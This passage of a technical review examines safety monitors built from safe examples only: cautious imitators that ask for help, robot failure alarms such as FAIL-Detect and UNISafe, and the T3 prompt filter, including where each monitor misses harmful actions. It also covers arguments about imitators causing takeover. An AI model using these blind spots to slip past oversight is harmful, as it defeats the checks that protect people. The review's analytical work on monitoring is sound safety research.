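The argument also matters for a monitor that flags any action the imitator finds improbable. No toaster smoked in the kitchen recordings, so the imitator's prediction for the smoking toaster depends on how many bits each possible response adds to a program that fits the recordings. Suppose "unplug it" adds 60 bits and some harmful response adds 40. From these additions alone, the imitator would give the harmful response about a million times the probability of the correct one. Any threshold that allowed a person to unplug the toaster would therefore also allow the harmful response.

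These numbers are invented, but safe recordings without a smoking toaster can't rule them out. In practice, a good imitator may have learned from other emergencies that people unplug dangerous appliances. The correct response would then have a much shorter description.

A monitor that averages improbability over a long run can also miss a few very improbable actions, because they barely raise the average. In the example above, the average was only 0.004 bits per step, far below the 0.469 bits per toss for ordinary records of the biased coins in an earlier section. Checking each step separately would catch a single action with a probability of 2^−40, but with a threshold of 1 in 1,000, it would miss ten actions that each have a probability of 1/16. Adding up the improbability over short stretches could catch those ten, but it would also raise more false alarms when people react sensibly to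 something new.

### Sampling from an imitator

How often the harmful plan occurs depends on how the system chooses its actions. An imitator that samples from its predictions would follow a plan with a probability of 2^−40 about once in a trillion such situations. An agent that searches for reward may follow the same plan every time. Many systems lie between these extremes. For example, a program that draws a million samples and keeps the one with the highest reward has a 63% chance of drawing a plan whose probability is one in a million.

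In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that even very advanced imitators that only sample would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, so an imitator that did so would be a very poor imitation. David Krueger has argued that an imitator might learn to "achieve X in the best possible way" instead of to "achieve X as a human would", because the first rule is often simpler. Cohen and Hutter reply that the imitator has to fit all its data, and that a model that acts like a human in most situations but optimally in a few special ones would be needlessly complicated.

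The switching programs in the theorem are such complicated models. The two papers are consistent, because a small weight rarely affects a sampler but may be enough to affect an optimiser. However, the theorem gives only a minimum weight for the switching programs. It doesn't show that all harmful models together have little weight, which must also be true for a sampler to be safe. The historical argument has a similar gap, since no record shows what people would do if they suddenly had total control.

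### An imitator that asks for help

The proposed remedy is an imitator that acts only where all plausible models of the demonstrator agree. It comes from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, and works as follows:

1. Rank the models by their current weight.
2. Keep each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it, where α is a small number that the designer chooses.
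3. Give each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it.
4. These probabilities usually add up to less than one. Use what is left over as the probability of asking the demonstrator to choose.

Suppose three models have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and α is 0.2. The third model drops out because its share of the combined weight is below α. One of the remaining models gives braking a probability of 0.9 and steering 0.1, while the other gives each 0.5. The imitator uses the lower probability for each action, so it brakes with probability 0.5, steers with probability 0.1, and asks for help with the remaining 0.4.

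If α is less than δ times the starting weight of the true model, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true model always stays among the models kept. In that case, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator would. Cohen and colleagues use this to fix the KL penalty, and they summarise the new rule as "Don't do anything I mightn't do". An agent within a given distance of the cautious imitator is also within that distance of the real demonstrator, so any finite limit on the distance rules out actions the demonstrator would never take, however simple those actions are.

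This resembles the tightest consistent set in the previous section, which accepts an action only if every remaining candidate allows it. Both methods assume that the truth is among the candidates, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda acknowledge is often unrealistic. The designer also has to estimate the true model's starting weight to choose α.

### The cost in human attention

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved that the need for help declines over time. If θₜ is the probability of asking at step t, A is the number of possible actions and w is the starting weight of the true model, then

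expected value of Σ θₜ³ ≤ A × (24/w + 12) / α³

This allows the imitator to keep asking forever, but less and less often. For example, θₜ = 1/√t satisfies a bound of this kind and leads to about 2,000 questions in the first million steps, by which time the imitator asks about once every thousand steps. The proven limit can be enormous, for example about 5 × 10¹⁹ with two actions, w = 0.001 and α = 0.00001.

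The imitator did much better in a simulation of a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. It considered about half a million models of how the agent chooses. Over 32,768 steps, roughly 12,000 of which called for a recommendation, it asked for help 487 times on average. In 20 runs, no client received recommendations odd enough to make them leave. But the true model was among those the imitator considered, and the task was very simple.

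In a discussion of Cohen's forum post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a much harder case. There are N equally weighted models, only one of which is correct, and N decisions. At every decision but one, a single wrong model disagrees with the rest. At the remaining decision, all the wrong models recommend the same catastrophic action and only the correct one disagrees. One model always dissents, and the learner can't tell whether that model is right, so it has to ask every time. If the correct model starts with a weight of 2^−40, the learner has to ask about a trillion questions.

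Cohen replied that this case is unrealistic, because ordinary observations would quickly rule out most wrong models. If each answer eliminated half of them, 40 questions would be enough. Vanessa Kosoy, another participant, sketched a method for predictable demonstrators in which the number of questions depends mainly on the ratio of the harmful models' weight to the correct model's. Christiano thought this ratio might be 2^100 or more. Cohen expected it to be small, since a harmful model that imitates a person well has to compute both what the person would do and when to deviate. Christiano objected that a program can be simpler than one of its own parts, for instance if it finds that part by running another program. They did not settle the question.

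Asking for help also works only if somebody is available and waiting is safe. A car can't safely stop in the middle of a junction until its demonstrator answers. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) develops a related approach for situations in which mistakes are permanent. Its agent asks a mentor when the current situation is far from those it has already asked about, aiming to avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor would. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes using plausible models to estimate an upper limit on the risk of each action before it takes effect. That method needs an explicit definition of harm, which safe examples alone don't provide.

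### Ideal learners and trained Transformers

A trained Transformer, unlike a Solomonoff inductor, doesn't keep a weighted list of all programs, so it need not give the switching programs a weight of 2^−Δ. Transformers do prefer simple rules, but the periodicity experiments showed that what is simple for them can differ from what is short as a program. The 40-bit figure therefore doesn't apply to any real model.

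Cohen and colleagues accept that the algorithm is unrealistic and that current systems are too weak to show the predicted failure in full. But they argue that Solomonoff induction represents extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so if an imitator that reasons this way still fails, developers should expect similar trouble as real systems become more careful and open-minded. They also cite Ilya Sutskever's argument that neural networks generalise well because they approximate a preference for short programs.

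This reply gives a reason for concern but no estimate of the problem's size. Less open-minded models are not necessarily safer, since they may confidently predict the wrong action in a new situation. The theorem does show that an imitator's remaining faults need not come from too little data or computing power, because the ideal imitator has unlimited computing power and still has this fault after any finite amount of data.

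This remedy is also hard to put into practice, because nobody knows how to compute the cautious imitator efficiently. One approximation is to train several models and ask for help when they disagree, which some researchers have already done to make imitation learning more robust. Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend it where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the trained models cover all the relevant possibilities. Models trained on the same safe recordings may all make the same mistake in a new situation, in which case they wouldn't disagree and so wouldn't ask for help.

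## Robot failure alarms built from successful runs

Several alarms for robot policies learn only from runs in which the robot completed its task. They are a practical test of the idea that behaviour unlike the good examples is probably bad. The test is imperfect because most of these alarms are meant to detect task failure, whether or not the failure causes harm.

### Turning a robot's situation into one number

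In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) introduced FAIL-Detect, an alarm for robot policies trained to imitate demonstrations. They argue that nobody can list every failure in advance. For example, one policy for putting a square nut on a peg let the nut slip early in some runs and late in others, sometimes failed to pick it up, and sometimes left it tilted on the peg. FAIL-Detect therefore learns what successful runs look like and flags departures from them.

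The policies plan a short sequence of movements, carry out the first few, and then plan again. Each time, FAIL-Detect computes a score from the latest observations (compressed camera images and the robot's own position), the planned movements, or both. A high score should mean that the run no longer resembles a successful one. Xu and colleagues compared nine scores, and the most consistent was a new one called logpZO. A network learns to turn observations from successful runs into noise that follows a standard normal distribution. For a new observation o, the network's output f(o) gives

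z = o + f(o)

score = z₁² + z₂² + … + z_d²

If o resembles the training observations, z looks like ordinary noise and the score is close to d, the number of values in z. An unfamiliar observation often gives a much higher score. Only high scores trigger the alarm, so it would accept an observation that maps to all zeros, which a typicality test would reject.

Three of the other scores work as follows:

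- RND uses a network with fixed random weights and trains a second network to reproduce its outputs on successful runs. The second network has learned nothing about other inputs, so a large mismatch suggests an unfamiliar situation.
- STAC, a 2024 method by Agia and others, draws 256 plans at each step and compares them with the previous plans for the same moments. Large differences suggest that the policy has become erratic.
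- PCA-kmeans groups the training observations into 64 clusters and measures the distance from a new observation to the nearest cluster centre.

### A threshold with a known false-alarm rate

FAIL-Detect sets its threshold by conformal prediction, a method that works with any score. Suppose an engineer records the highest score in each of 19 successful runs. If a new successful run comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 20, so it has a 1 in 20 chance of scoring highest. An alarm that goes off only above the highest of the 19 recorded scores will therefore stop at most 5% of successful runs.

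More generally, with n calibration runs and an allowed false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the k-th lowest score, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With 99 runs and α = 0.05, k is 95. The guarantee holds whatever the shape of the distribution or the quality of the score, provided that the new run and the calibration runs are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. A run in a new kitchen generally breaks this condition.

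Conformal prediction's guarantee on false alarms does not limit how many failures the alarm misses. If each run's score were a random number, the alarm would still go off on at most 5% of successful runs, but it would catch only about 5% of failures.

FAIL-Detect also allows for scores that normally change during a run. A typical score might be 2 while the arm approaches an object and 10 while the gripper closes. A constant threshold of 11 would then ignore a suspicious score of 8 during the approach. FAIL-Detect divides the calibration runs into two groups and proceeds in four steps:

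1. From the first group, it computes the average score μₜ at each time step t. In the simulated tasks, it also computes a width sₜ that reflects how much scores vary at that step.
2. For each run in the second group, it finds the largest value of (scoreₜ − μₜ) / sₜ at any time step.
3. It applies conformal prediction to these largest values to get a number h, with α = 0.05.
4. In use, it raises the alarm when the score exceeds μₜ + h × sₜ.

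Because step 2 takes the largest value in each run, the 5% limit applies to whole runs. If each of 100 steps had its own 5% threshold and the steps were independent, more than 99% of successful runs would set off the alarm.

The 5% limit requires at least 19 runs in the second group. With 18, the formula gives k = 19, but there is no 19th value. In five of the eight calibrations on real robots, this group had only 12 to 18 runs. With 12 runs, even setting the threshold at the highest value limits false alarms only to 1 in 13, or about 8%.

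The calibration runs come from the policy itself, not from human demonstrations. For the nut task, Xu and colleagues used 898 successful runs. The policy succeeded about 90% of the time, so collecting that many would normally also produce about 100 failures. The alarm doesn't use those failures, but someone still has to let them happen and separate them from the successes.

### How well FAIL-Detect worked

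The simulated tasks were placing a nut, putting a can in a bin, passing a hammer from one arm to another, and assembling a frame. In half of the test settings, the camera moved up 10 cm during the run. A real two-armed robot also folded a towel and cleaned up a spill. To make these tasks unfamiliar, the researchers crumpled the towel and put a blue spatula next to it in the folding task, and replaced the usual white or grey cleaning towel with a green one in the spill task.

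They measured results by balanced accuracy:

(share of failures flagged + share of successes not flagged) / 2

With the best score for each setting, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. An alarm that always or never goes off has a balanced accuracy of 50%, however rare failures are. One that flags 5% of successful runs and misses 43% of failures reaches 76%. The averages are somewhat optimistic, since a developer would have to choose a score before knowing which works best.

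In simulation, logpZO ranked in the top three scores for accuracy in 11 of 16 comparisons, RND in 10, STAC in 9 and PCA-kmeans in 3. On the real robot, logpZO ranked in the top three in 9 of 12 comparisons. STAC was too slow to test there because it took 1.45 seconds per step in simulation, compared with about 0.04 seconds for logpZO.

An alarm also has to come in time. Successful runs of the nut task averaged 151 steps, but STAC's alarm came after an average of 352. With FAIL-Detect's time-varying threshold, STAC's average fell to 119 steps, although this threshold made it less accurate on some other tasks. logpZO's alarms usually came before a successful run would have ended. In several examples, its score jumped when the gripper lost hold of the nut or when both arms dropped the hammer. An alarm at that moment comes too late to prevent the drop but can limit the damage.

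### Planning to avoid uncertainty

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) introduces UNISafe, a filter designed to intervene before a failure starts. It uses a world model, a network that compresses each observation into a list of numbers z and predicts how z will change after an action. This lets a program test actions without moving the robot.

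UNISafe extends LatentSafe, a filter that Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy published in 2025. LatentSafe trains a classifier ℓ(z) to give negative values for states that people have labelled as failures. It then computes a safety value, which apart from a discount factor is

V(z) = min( ℓ(z), max over actions of V(z′) )

where z′ is the predicted next state. V is negative if even the best actions lead to failure. For a car travelling fast towards a nearby wall, V may be negative well before the crash. When a policy proposes an action, the filter predicts the next state. If V is too low there, the filter substitutes the safest action it has found.

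This fails if the world model's predictions are wrong. Seo and colleagues show a simulated car driving into a region that no training run had entered. The world model predicted that the car would suddenly jump to a safe place, so a filter that relied on it would not detect the danger.

UNISafe therefore estimates the world model's epistemic uncertainty. Five or ten additional networks learn to predict z′ from z and the action, and each gives a normal distribution over possible outcomes. The uncertainty is

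u = entropy of the averaged prediction − average entropy of the separate predictions

If all the networks predict the same wide distribution, the two terms are equal and u is zero, even though the outcome is random. If each network predicts a narrow distribution in a different place, u is large, which suggests that the training data did not determine the answer.

Conformal prediction sets a limit ε on this uncertainty, using familiar runs held out from training. In the car experiments, it ensures that at least 95% of new familiar runs stay within the limit for at least 95% of their steps. UNISafe then treats any higher uncertainty as a failure by replacing ℓ(z) with

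min( ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) )

where κ is a positive constant. The planner now avoids situations from which every available action would lead to known failures or high uncertainty.

In-distribution barrier functions, which Castañeda and others proposed in 2023, also keep a robot close to its training data. A barrier function is positive in permitted states, here the familiar ones, and the filter rejects actions that would lower it towards zero too quickly. Seo and colleagues object that such methods either count only safe runs as familiar or lack a calibrated test of familiarity, which limits their use in complex settings.

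### A car that had never entered the danger zone

The clearest safe-only test of UNISafe used a simulated car with a constant speed and three steering options. The car failed if it went more than 0.6 m above or below the centre line of its field. The training data consisted of 1,000 safe runs, all within this limit. The researchers knew the car's exact equations of motion, so they could calculate which states were truly unsafe.

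UNISafe missed 5% of the unsafe states and flagged 7% of the safe ones, for a balanced accuracy of 94%. When its own safety policy steered the car, 97% of test runs stayed safe. An alternative that measured only how common each z was in the data missed 44% of the unsafe states. The world model tends to turn unfamiliar situations into familiar-looking values of z, so the filter has to consider the action as well. Raising the threshold ε by 0.3 made UNISafe miss more than half of the unsafe states.

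This task suits the method unusually well because the region missing from the data was also the dangerous one. In a second task, the car had to avoid a round obstacle in the middle of its field. The area beyond the field was unfamiliar but harmless, and treating it as a failure would have penalised cars that had avoided the obstacle. Seo and colleagues therefore used the car's true position to switch off the uncertainty penalty outside the field. An engineer can't make such an exception for every harmless novelty in a real home.

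The second task also shows how much a few bad runs can add. The training data contained 1,000 expert runs that avoided the obstacle and a varying number of runs with random steering, some of which hit it. The table gives the balanced accuracy of each filter:

| Random runs added | 0 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LatentSafe | 50% | 79% | 84% | 75% | 97% | 97% |
| UNISafe | 84% | 93% | 93% | 92% | 97% | 97% |

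Without random runs, LatentSafe had no failures to learn from and did no better than chance. UNISafe reached 84% from safe runs alone. Adding ten random runs raised this to 93%, even though failures then made up only 0.4% of the states in the data. With 500 random runs, the uncertainty estimate made no difference. Random runs both supply labelled collisions and teach the world model what happens near the obstacle, and the experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

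In the main comparison, with 50 random runs, LatentSafe accepted 30% of the unsafe states and UNISafe 5%. From 181 difficult starting positions that faced the obstacle, LatentSafe kept the car safe in 63% of runs and UNISafe in 82%. Over all of the roughly 10,000 safe starting positions, LatentSafe kept it safe in 98% of runs and UNISafe in 97%, so UNISafe did better at this only in the difficult cases.

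### Pulling blocks from a stack

In a more complex simulated task, a robot arm had to pull out the middle block of a stack of three so that the top block landed on the bottom one. Seo and colleagues trained a policy by reinforcement learning and tested it with each filter from 1,000 random starts. The SafeOnly version uses the uncertainty estimate but is trained only on successful runs.

| Filter | Data for the filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished |
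|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| SafeOnly | 1,500 successful runs | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| LatentSafe | 3,000 runs, safe and unsafe | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | the same 3,000 runs | 72% | 20% | 8% |

SafeOnly prevented about a third of the failures and did slightly better than LatentSafe, which had labelled failures and twice as many runs. But failures were still common, and Seo and colleagues conclude that successful runs alone are insufficient in complex settings. When they varied the blocks' size, weight and friction, SafeOnly reduced the failure rate only from 52% to 46%, whereas UNISafe reduced it to 22%.

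Another test used a diffusion policy cloned from 200 safe runs. Without a filter, it failed in 44% of runs, which is further evidence that safe demonstrations do not ensure a safe policy. SafeOnly reduced the failure rate to 38% and UNISafe reduced it to 15%, but the share of unfinished runs rose from 4% to 12% with SafeOnly and 28% with UNISafe.

A real robot arm then played Jenga, a game in which players remove blocks from a tower without toppling it. The data consisted of 480 successful runs, 90 failures and 150 runs of random movements that did not touch the tower. The researchers replayed the actions from 50 runs in which the tower had fallen. It fell again in 82% of runs with the LatentSafe filter and 8% with the UNISafe filter. Both filters had learned from failures, so the result does not show what safe-only training can achieve on real hardware.

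### Mapping where a policy succeeds

A monitor can also learn in which situations a particular policy works. *TAIL-Safe* (Ahmed and Begum, 2026) estimates the set of states and actions from which a cloned policy will complete its task. The policy learns from 45 demonstrations per task. The monitor then needs about 500 runs of the policy in a simulation built from 100 photographs of the scene. The researchers disturb the policy and move the objects so that about 40% of these runs fail. TAIL-Safe therefore doesn't train only on safe examples, though it avoids collecting failures on the real robot.

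TAIL-Safe's score combines three measures: whether the object is in view, whether the camera image resembles the demonstrations, and whether the gripper is well placed for a grasp. One network learns how to weight these measures at each stage of the task. Another network, Q, predicts the lowest combined score in the rest of the run. If Q predicts a negative score for a proposed action, TAIL-Safe changes the action in small steps that raise the predicted score.

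In tests on a real arm, the researchers moved objects by up to 5 cm and turned them by up to 30 degrees. The policy alone succeeded in 20–25% of runs, but with TAIL-Safe it succeeded in all 50 runs of each of two tasks. Fifty successes are still compatible with a failure rate of nearly 6%. The predictions also became unreliable when objects were moved further. In the conference abstract, Ahmed and Begum say success is guaranteed from within the estimated set, but in the full paper they claim only empirical assurance under conditions like those in the simulation.

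The labelled failures were important for weighting the measures. With equal weights, the combined score recognised none of the successful runs as safe. The gripper hides the object during a grasp, so a poor view is normal then but a bad sign earlier in the run. Training on both successful and failed runs taught the network this difference.

Ahmed and Begum also tried an alarm based on disagreement between five separately trained copies of the policy. Its AUROC was 0.525, barely above chance, because the copies tended to choose the same wrong action when the policy failed under familiar conditions.

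### What bad examples add

*OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) uses unsafe examples to train a policy instead of an alarm. Most of its training data is a large set of recordings that show the task done well, with varying degrees of safety. A small set of "non-preferred" recordings also shows the task done well, but far beyond the safety limits. These could come from drivers who run red lights, for example. Nobody labels the individual steps in either set.

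OSIL learns a cost for each action in each state. It adds these costs up over a run to get a total C, and trains the costs so that a non-preferred run N usually has a higher total than an ordinary run U:

P(N is less safe than U) = e^C(N) / (e^C(N) + e^C(U))

Totals of 3 and 1 give a probability of 88%. The policy then imitates the large set while avoiding actions that lead to high costs.

On six simulated tasks with speed limits or hazards, OSIL was about as safe as a method that received the true costs and rewards. In one navigation task, Burnwal and colleagues reduced the number of non-preferred recordings from 50 to 20, 10 and 5. The policy gradually became less safe because the smaller sets covered fewer kinds of unsafe behaviour, but it remained safer than the alternatives they tested.

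Both sets of recordings show the task done well, so they differ mainly in danger, not skill. Successful runs without safety labels can't provide this comparison. Miyamoto, Suzuki and Ogata (2026), in *How to Utilize Failure Demo Data?*, suggest that the most useful failures are near misses, which differ from successes only in the details that matter. They trained a Transformer policy on 50 successful and 50 failed demonstrations of lifting a cube, and developed a measure to find the failures most similar to successes. In simulation, this measure identified failures that were useful for training. They aimed to complete the task more often, not to avoid harm.

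### Harmless novelty

The real-robot tests of FAIL-Detect show that an alarm can overreact to new conditions. Most scores became less accurate there when their thresholds were set in familiar conditions, and some flagged nearly every successful run. The policies still succeeded in 52–76% of runs with the crumpled red towel or the green one, though Xu and colleagues note that many of these successes were slow or jerky and perhaps should count as failures. In simulation, the original thresholds still worked well after the camera moved.

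Recalibrating the alarm with successful runs from the new conditions reduced the problem. This makes the false-alarm guarantee relevant again, but the robot has to operate without a valid alarm threshold while those runs are collected.

When the target block in the Jenga tower had a new colour, uncertainty stayed below the limit and UNISafe's filter continued to work. When the camera images changed much more, even the filter's backup actions exceeded the limit, so the robot stopped. These examples are too few to show how often harmless novelty would stop the robot. The larger share of unfinished runs in the block task suggests that the filter can stop many runs unnecessarily, though some of those runs might have failed without it.

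How a method combines unfamiliar steps also affects how cautious it is. In *Learning to Maintain Safety Through Expert Demonstrations in Settings with Unknown Constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) criticise methods that multiply the estimated safety of every step in a run. If each of 100 steps has an estimated safety of 98%, the product is 13%, so the whole run looks unsafe. Their method penalises each unfamiliar state separately, so an agent can pass through one and return to familiar conditions. But the agent has to practise in the environment and observe rewards, so it may enter unsafe states while it learns.

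### Harm in familiar states

A familiar situation can still be dangerous. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that a world model's predictions can be wrong even when its uncertainty is low. Xu and colleagues found that their learned scores sometimes depended more on simple facts, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the camera images. Such a score could fail to reflect a worker's hand in the machine if only the camera showed it.

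Harm during successful runs is even harder to detect, because the alarm learns to treat it as normal. Suppose that 40% of successful runs break a safety rule, which is within the range Fan and colleagues found in simulated kitchens. An engineer calibrates an alarm on these runs so that it flags at most 5% of them. Out of every 100 runs, the alarm then catches at most 5 of the 40 unsafe ones, even if it flags no safe runs. A better score can't raise this limit, because the threshold sets it. The engineer would have to remove the unsafe runs before calibration, which requires a test of safety separate from task success.

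## Filters for language models built from harmless text

Developers of text filters can avoid some of this sorting, because large collections of prompts that people selected as harmless already exist. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues used such prompts in *Trust The Typical* (ICLR 2026) to build a filter called T3, which learns what harmless prompts look like and flags any text that differs too much from them. The researchers argue that filters trained on known attacks will always lag behind the attackers, and that harmless prompts occupy a limited region (the typical set described earlier) that a program can learn from examples.

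### Twelve numbers for each text

T3 uses one-class classification, in which a program learns a boundary around one class without examples of any other. It passes each text through three encoders, which are neural networks that give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. For each encoder, it then measures in four ways how close the text is to a set of safe reference prompts.

Suppose there are 1,000 reference prompts, and T3 draws a ball around each one that just reaches its fifth-nearest neighbour among the others. Two of the measurements are:

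- whether any of these balls contains the new text
- how many of them contain it

A new prompt from the same source has about a 5 in 1,000 chance of falling inside any given ball, so on average it falls inside about five of the 1,000 balls. A text unlike all the reference prompts may fall inside none.

For the other two, T3 draws a ball around the new text that reaches its fifth-nearest neighbour among the other texts under test. It records:

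- what share of the reference prompts lie inside this ball
- whether any of them do, which the paper calls coverage

Three encoders with four measurements each give twelve numbers per text. T3 then models the twelve numbers that safe prompts produce, using about 40,000 such prompts in the main tests. One version estimates how common each combination of numbers is by adding together up to 64 bell-shaped distributions. The other is a one-class support vector machine, which computes

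s(t) = Σ αᵢ × exp(−γ‖t − tᵢ‖²) − ρ

Here, t is the new text's list of twelve numbers, and each tᵢ is the list for one safe training prompt. Training sets the weights αᵢ and the cutoff ρ, and γ controls how close two lists must be to count as similar. When t is far from the safe prompts' lists, the result is low and the text is suspicious.

Ganguly and colleagues also prove that the measurements can reveal a difference between two sources of text. If r(y) is the density of reference prompts at a point y divided by the density of new texts there, average coverage approaches

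1 − average of e^(−c × r(y))

where c depends on the number of neighbours and the sizes of the two sets. If both sources are the same, r is 1 everywhere, so with c = 1 the average coverage is 63%. If r is 0.2 for half of the new texts and 1.8 for the rest, it falls to 51%. However, the proof applies to any difference between the sources, including a harmless one. It also concerns averages over many texts, so it guarantees nothing about a single prompt.

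### How well T3 did

The main tests use two scores, AUROC and FPR@95. AUROC here measures how well a filter separates harmful texts from safe prompts. The paper defines FPR@95 as the share of safe prompts that a filter flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of harmful texts. A developer with only safe prompts could not set that threshold, because choosing it requires harmful examples.

The table shows results for the support vector version of T3 and the lowest FPR@95 among the other filters in each test. Perspective API is a commercial service that scores toxicity, and PolyGuard and Llama Guard are language models trained on labelled examples.

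| Source of the harmful text | T3, AUROC | T3, FPR@95 | Best other filter, FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive tweets) | 0.994 | 2.0% | 51.7% (Perspective API) |
| Davidson (hateful or offensive tweets) | 0.991 | 3.5% | 10.7% (Perspective API) |
| Civil Comments (comments on news sites) | 0.968 | 17.2% | 14.1% (Perspective API) |
| AdvBench (harmful instructions) | 0.958 | 17.3% | 66.5% (PolyGuard) |
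| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 0.810 | 58.5% | 36.0% (Llama Guard 3) |
| BeaverTails (harmful questions) | 0.608 | 87.6% | 72.7% (PolyGuard) |
| XSTest (unsafe requests that resemble safe ones) | 0.580 | 87.6% | 73.8% (Perspective API) |
| OR-Bench (toxic prompts) | 0.934 | 25.2% | 14.8% (Llama Guard 3) |

The paper compares T3's 2.0% on OffensEval with 75.2% for "the best baseline", a guard model called DuoGuard. Perspective API, which scored 51.7% on the same test, is a fairer comparison, and T3 still did far better. T3's results ranged from excellent to little better than chance on jailbreak prompts, which try to make a model ignore its safety training, and on plain harmful requests.

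OR-Bench tests whether a filter wrongly blocks safe prompts that sound dangerous. T3 had the highest AUROC on this benchmark, just ahead of DuoGuard's 0.931. But the researchers had fitted T3 to 3,500 of the benchmark's safe prompts, an advantage that the trained guard models did not have.

The published figures don't quite fit the definition of FPR@95. In one test with 46 jailbreak prompts and 250 safe ones, the score was 4.35%, which matches 2 prompts out of 46 but no whole number out of 250. T3's OR-Bench scores likewise match whole numbers of prompts out of the 600 harmful ones, but not out of the 1,500 safe ones. The scores seem to be the share of harmful texts that a filter misses when it flags 5% of safe ones. If so, T3 caught 98% of the offensive tweets at a false-alarm rate of 5%, which is still a strong result.

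### Danger, style and topic

In most of these tests, the harmful texts came from one collection and the safe prompts, mainly instructions and questions for an assistant, came from another. A filter that only distinguished tweets from instructions would therefore do very well on OffensEval, even if it could not recognise an insult. The tweet collections also contain inoffensive tweets. Scoring those would show how much of the result depends on style, but the paper does not report such a test.

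The same problem affects the tests on specialised subjects. T3 reached an AUROC above 0.99 on harmful text about computer code and human resources, but the safe examples were general prompts, so it might have flagged harmless questions about parental leave just as often. In another experiment, Ganguly and colleagues used mathematics problems as the safe set and texts on philosophy, literature and cooking as the foreign set. Nearly every method separated the two almost perfectly. They present this as a useful way to keep an assistant on its subject, but it also shows that these filters respond to harmless changes of topic.

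In the multilingual tests, the support vector version scored between 0.977 and 0.982 on toxic prompts in 14 languages. The researchers say they trained it only on safe English text, and they describe no safe test prompts in the other 13 languages. Its success in German, for example, might therefore come partly from detecting that the text isn't English. This can't explain the English score of 0.980, but that score could still reflect the prompts' style.

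Another test used WildGuardMix, a collection that labels prompts as harmful or harmless and also marks those written as attacks. The researchers counted a prompt as harmful if it was labelled harmful or marked as an attack, so flagging a harmless prompt written as an attack counted as correct. They took the safe half of the test from their usual collections.

Two results suggest that T3 detects more than style. In OR-Bench, the safe and toxic prompts come from the same benchmark, and T3 still ranked about 93% of pairs correctly. It also caught 44 of the 46 jailbreak prompts mentioned above, whose designers worded them to look like innocent questions. However, prompts from one attack method may share other features, and 46 is a small sample.

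The closest match in style came from HH-RLHF, a collection of answer pairs in which people chose the better answer. Ganguly and colleagues treated the chosen answers as safe and the rejected ones as harmful. No method did significantly better than chance. They blame the data, because many of the "safe" answers contain profanity and the two answers in a pair often differ by only a few words. But according to an appendix, a quarter of the 40,000 safe training prompts in the main toxicity tests also came from HH-RLHF. They don't list it as a source in the main text, where they say that the training data contain nothing toxic.

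They conclude that filters of this kind work only when safe and harmful texts occupy separate regions. This is the second premise of the earlier argument for a safe-only monitor. They add that filters trained on labelled harm also fail when the data change, and suggest using T3 as a first screen before a slower model that considers the user's intent. No independent group seems to have repeated the experiments with safe texts that match the harmful ones in style.

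T3 uses only safe prompts in its last stage, but its encoders had already learned from broad collections of text, which presumably included insults and dangerous instructions. The encoders may therefore have learned to place insults near other insults. They might or might not have learned this if their developers had removed harmful text from pretraining.

T3's performance also depends on the encoder. When the researchers repeated the OffensEval test with a larger encoder of 4 billion parameters, T3's FPR@95 rose from about 2% to between 31% and 41%. With an 8-billion-parameter encoder, it was between 28% and 40%.

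### The effect of other texts in the test

Two of T3's four measurements depend on which other texts are tested at the same time. If 500 similar insults are tested together, each one's five nearest neighbours are other insults, so the ball around it is small. That ball probably contains no safe reference prompts, which makes the insult look unlike safe text.

Suppose a single insult arrives among thousands of harmless prompts. Its ball has to grow until it contains five of those prompts. If the reference set is about as large as the set of new texts, the ball will usually also contain about five reference prompts. T3 would find the same for a harmless prompt, so these two measurements would be of little use for detecting the insult.

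A version without these measurements had an FPR@95 of between 21% and 35% on four benchmarks, compared with at most 1.6% for the full version in the same experiment. The higher figures may be a better guide to performance when harmful prompts are rare and unlike each other.

The effect might also help explain the AdvBench result. A simpler method that measures only the distance to the nearest safe prompts had an AUROC of 0.425 on AdvBench, so it rated the harmful instructions as slightly more typical than the safe prompts. The image models made a similar error with photographs of house numbers. T3 may have done better partly because AdvBench's instructions resemble one another, but the paper doesn't report a test that would settle this.

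### When harmful prompts are rare

Neither AUROC nor FPR@95 depends on how common harmful prompts are, but the usefulness of a flag does. If π is the share of prompts that are harmful, r the share of those that the filter catches, and f the share of safe prompts that it flags, then

share of flags that are correct = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

If one in 10,000 prompts to a service is harmful, a filter that catches 95% of harmful prompts and flags 2% of safe ones will mostly flag safe prompts. Out of a million prompts, it catches 95 of the 100 harmful ones but also flags 19,998 safe ones, so fewer than 0.5% of its flags are correct. If T3's OffensEval score instead means that it catches 98% of harmful prompts and flags 5% of safe ones, only about 0.2% of its flags are correct. For a filter that catches 95% of harmful prompts and flags 21% of safe ones, the share is below 0.05%.

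For half the flags to be correct, the filter could flag only about one safe prompt in 10,500. To be 95% confident that the rate is that low, an engineer would need to run about 31,500 safe prompts without a false alarm, and those prompts would have to resemble the ones real users send.

A filter with many false alarms can still save work as a first screen. In the example with 2% false alarms, a slower second check would process about 20,000 prompts instead of a million. If the second check confirmed 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly confirmed 1% of the rest, about 30% of the final flags would be correct, assuming the two checks' errors are independent. Harmful prompts missed by the first screen would still get through.

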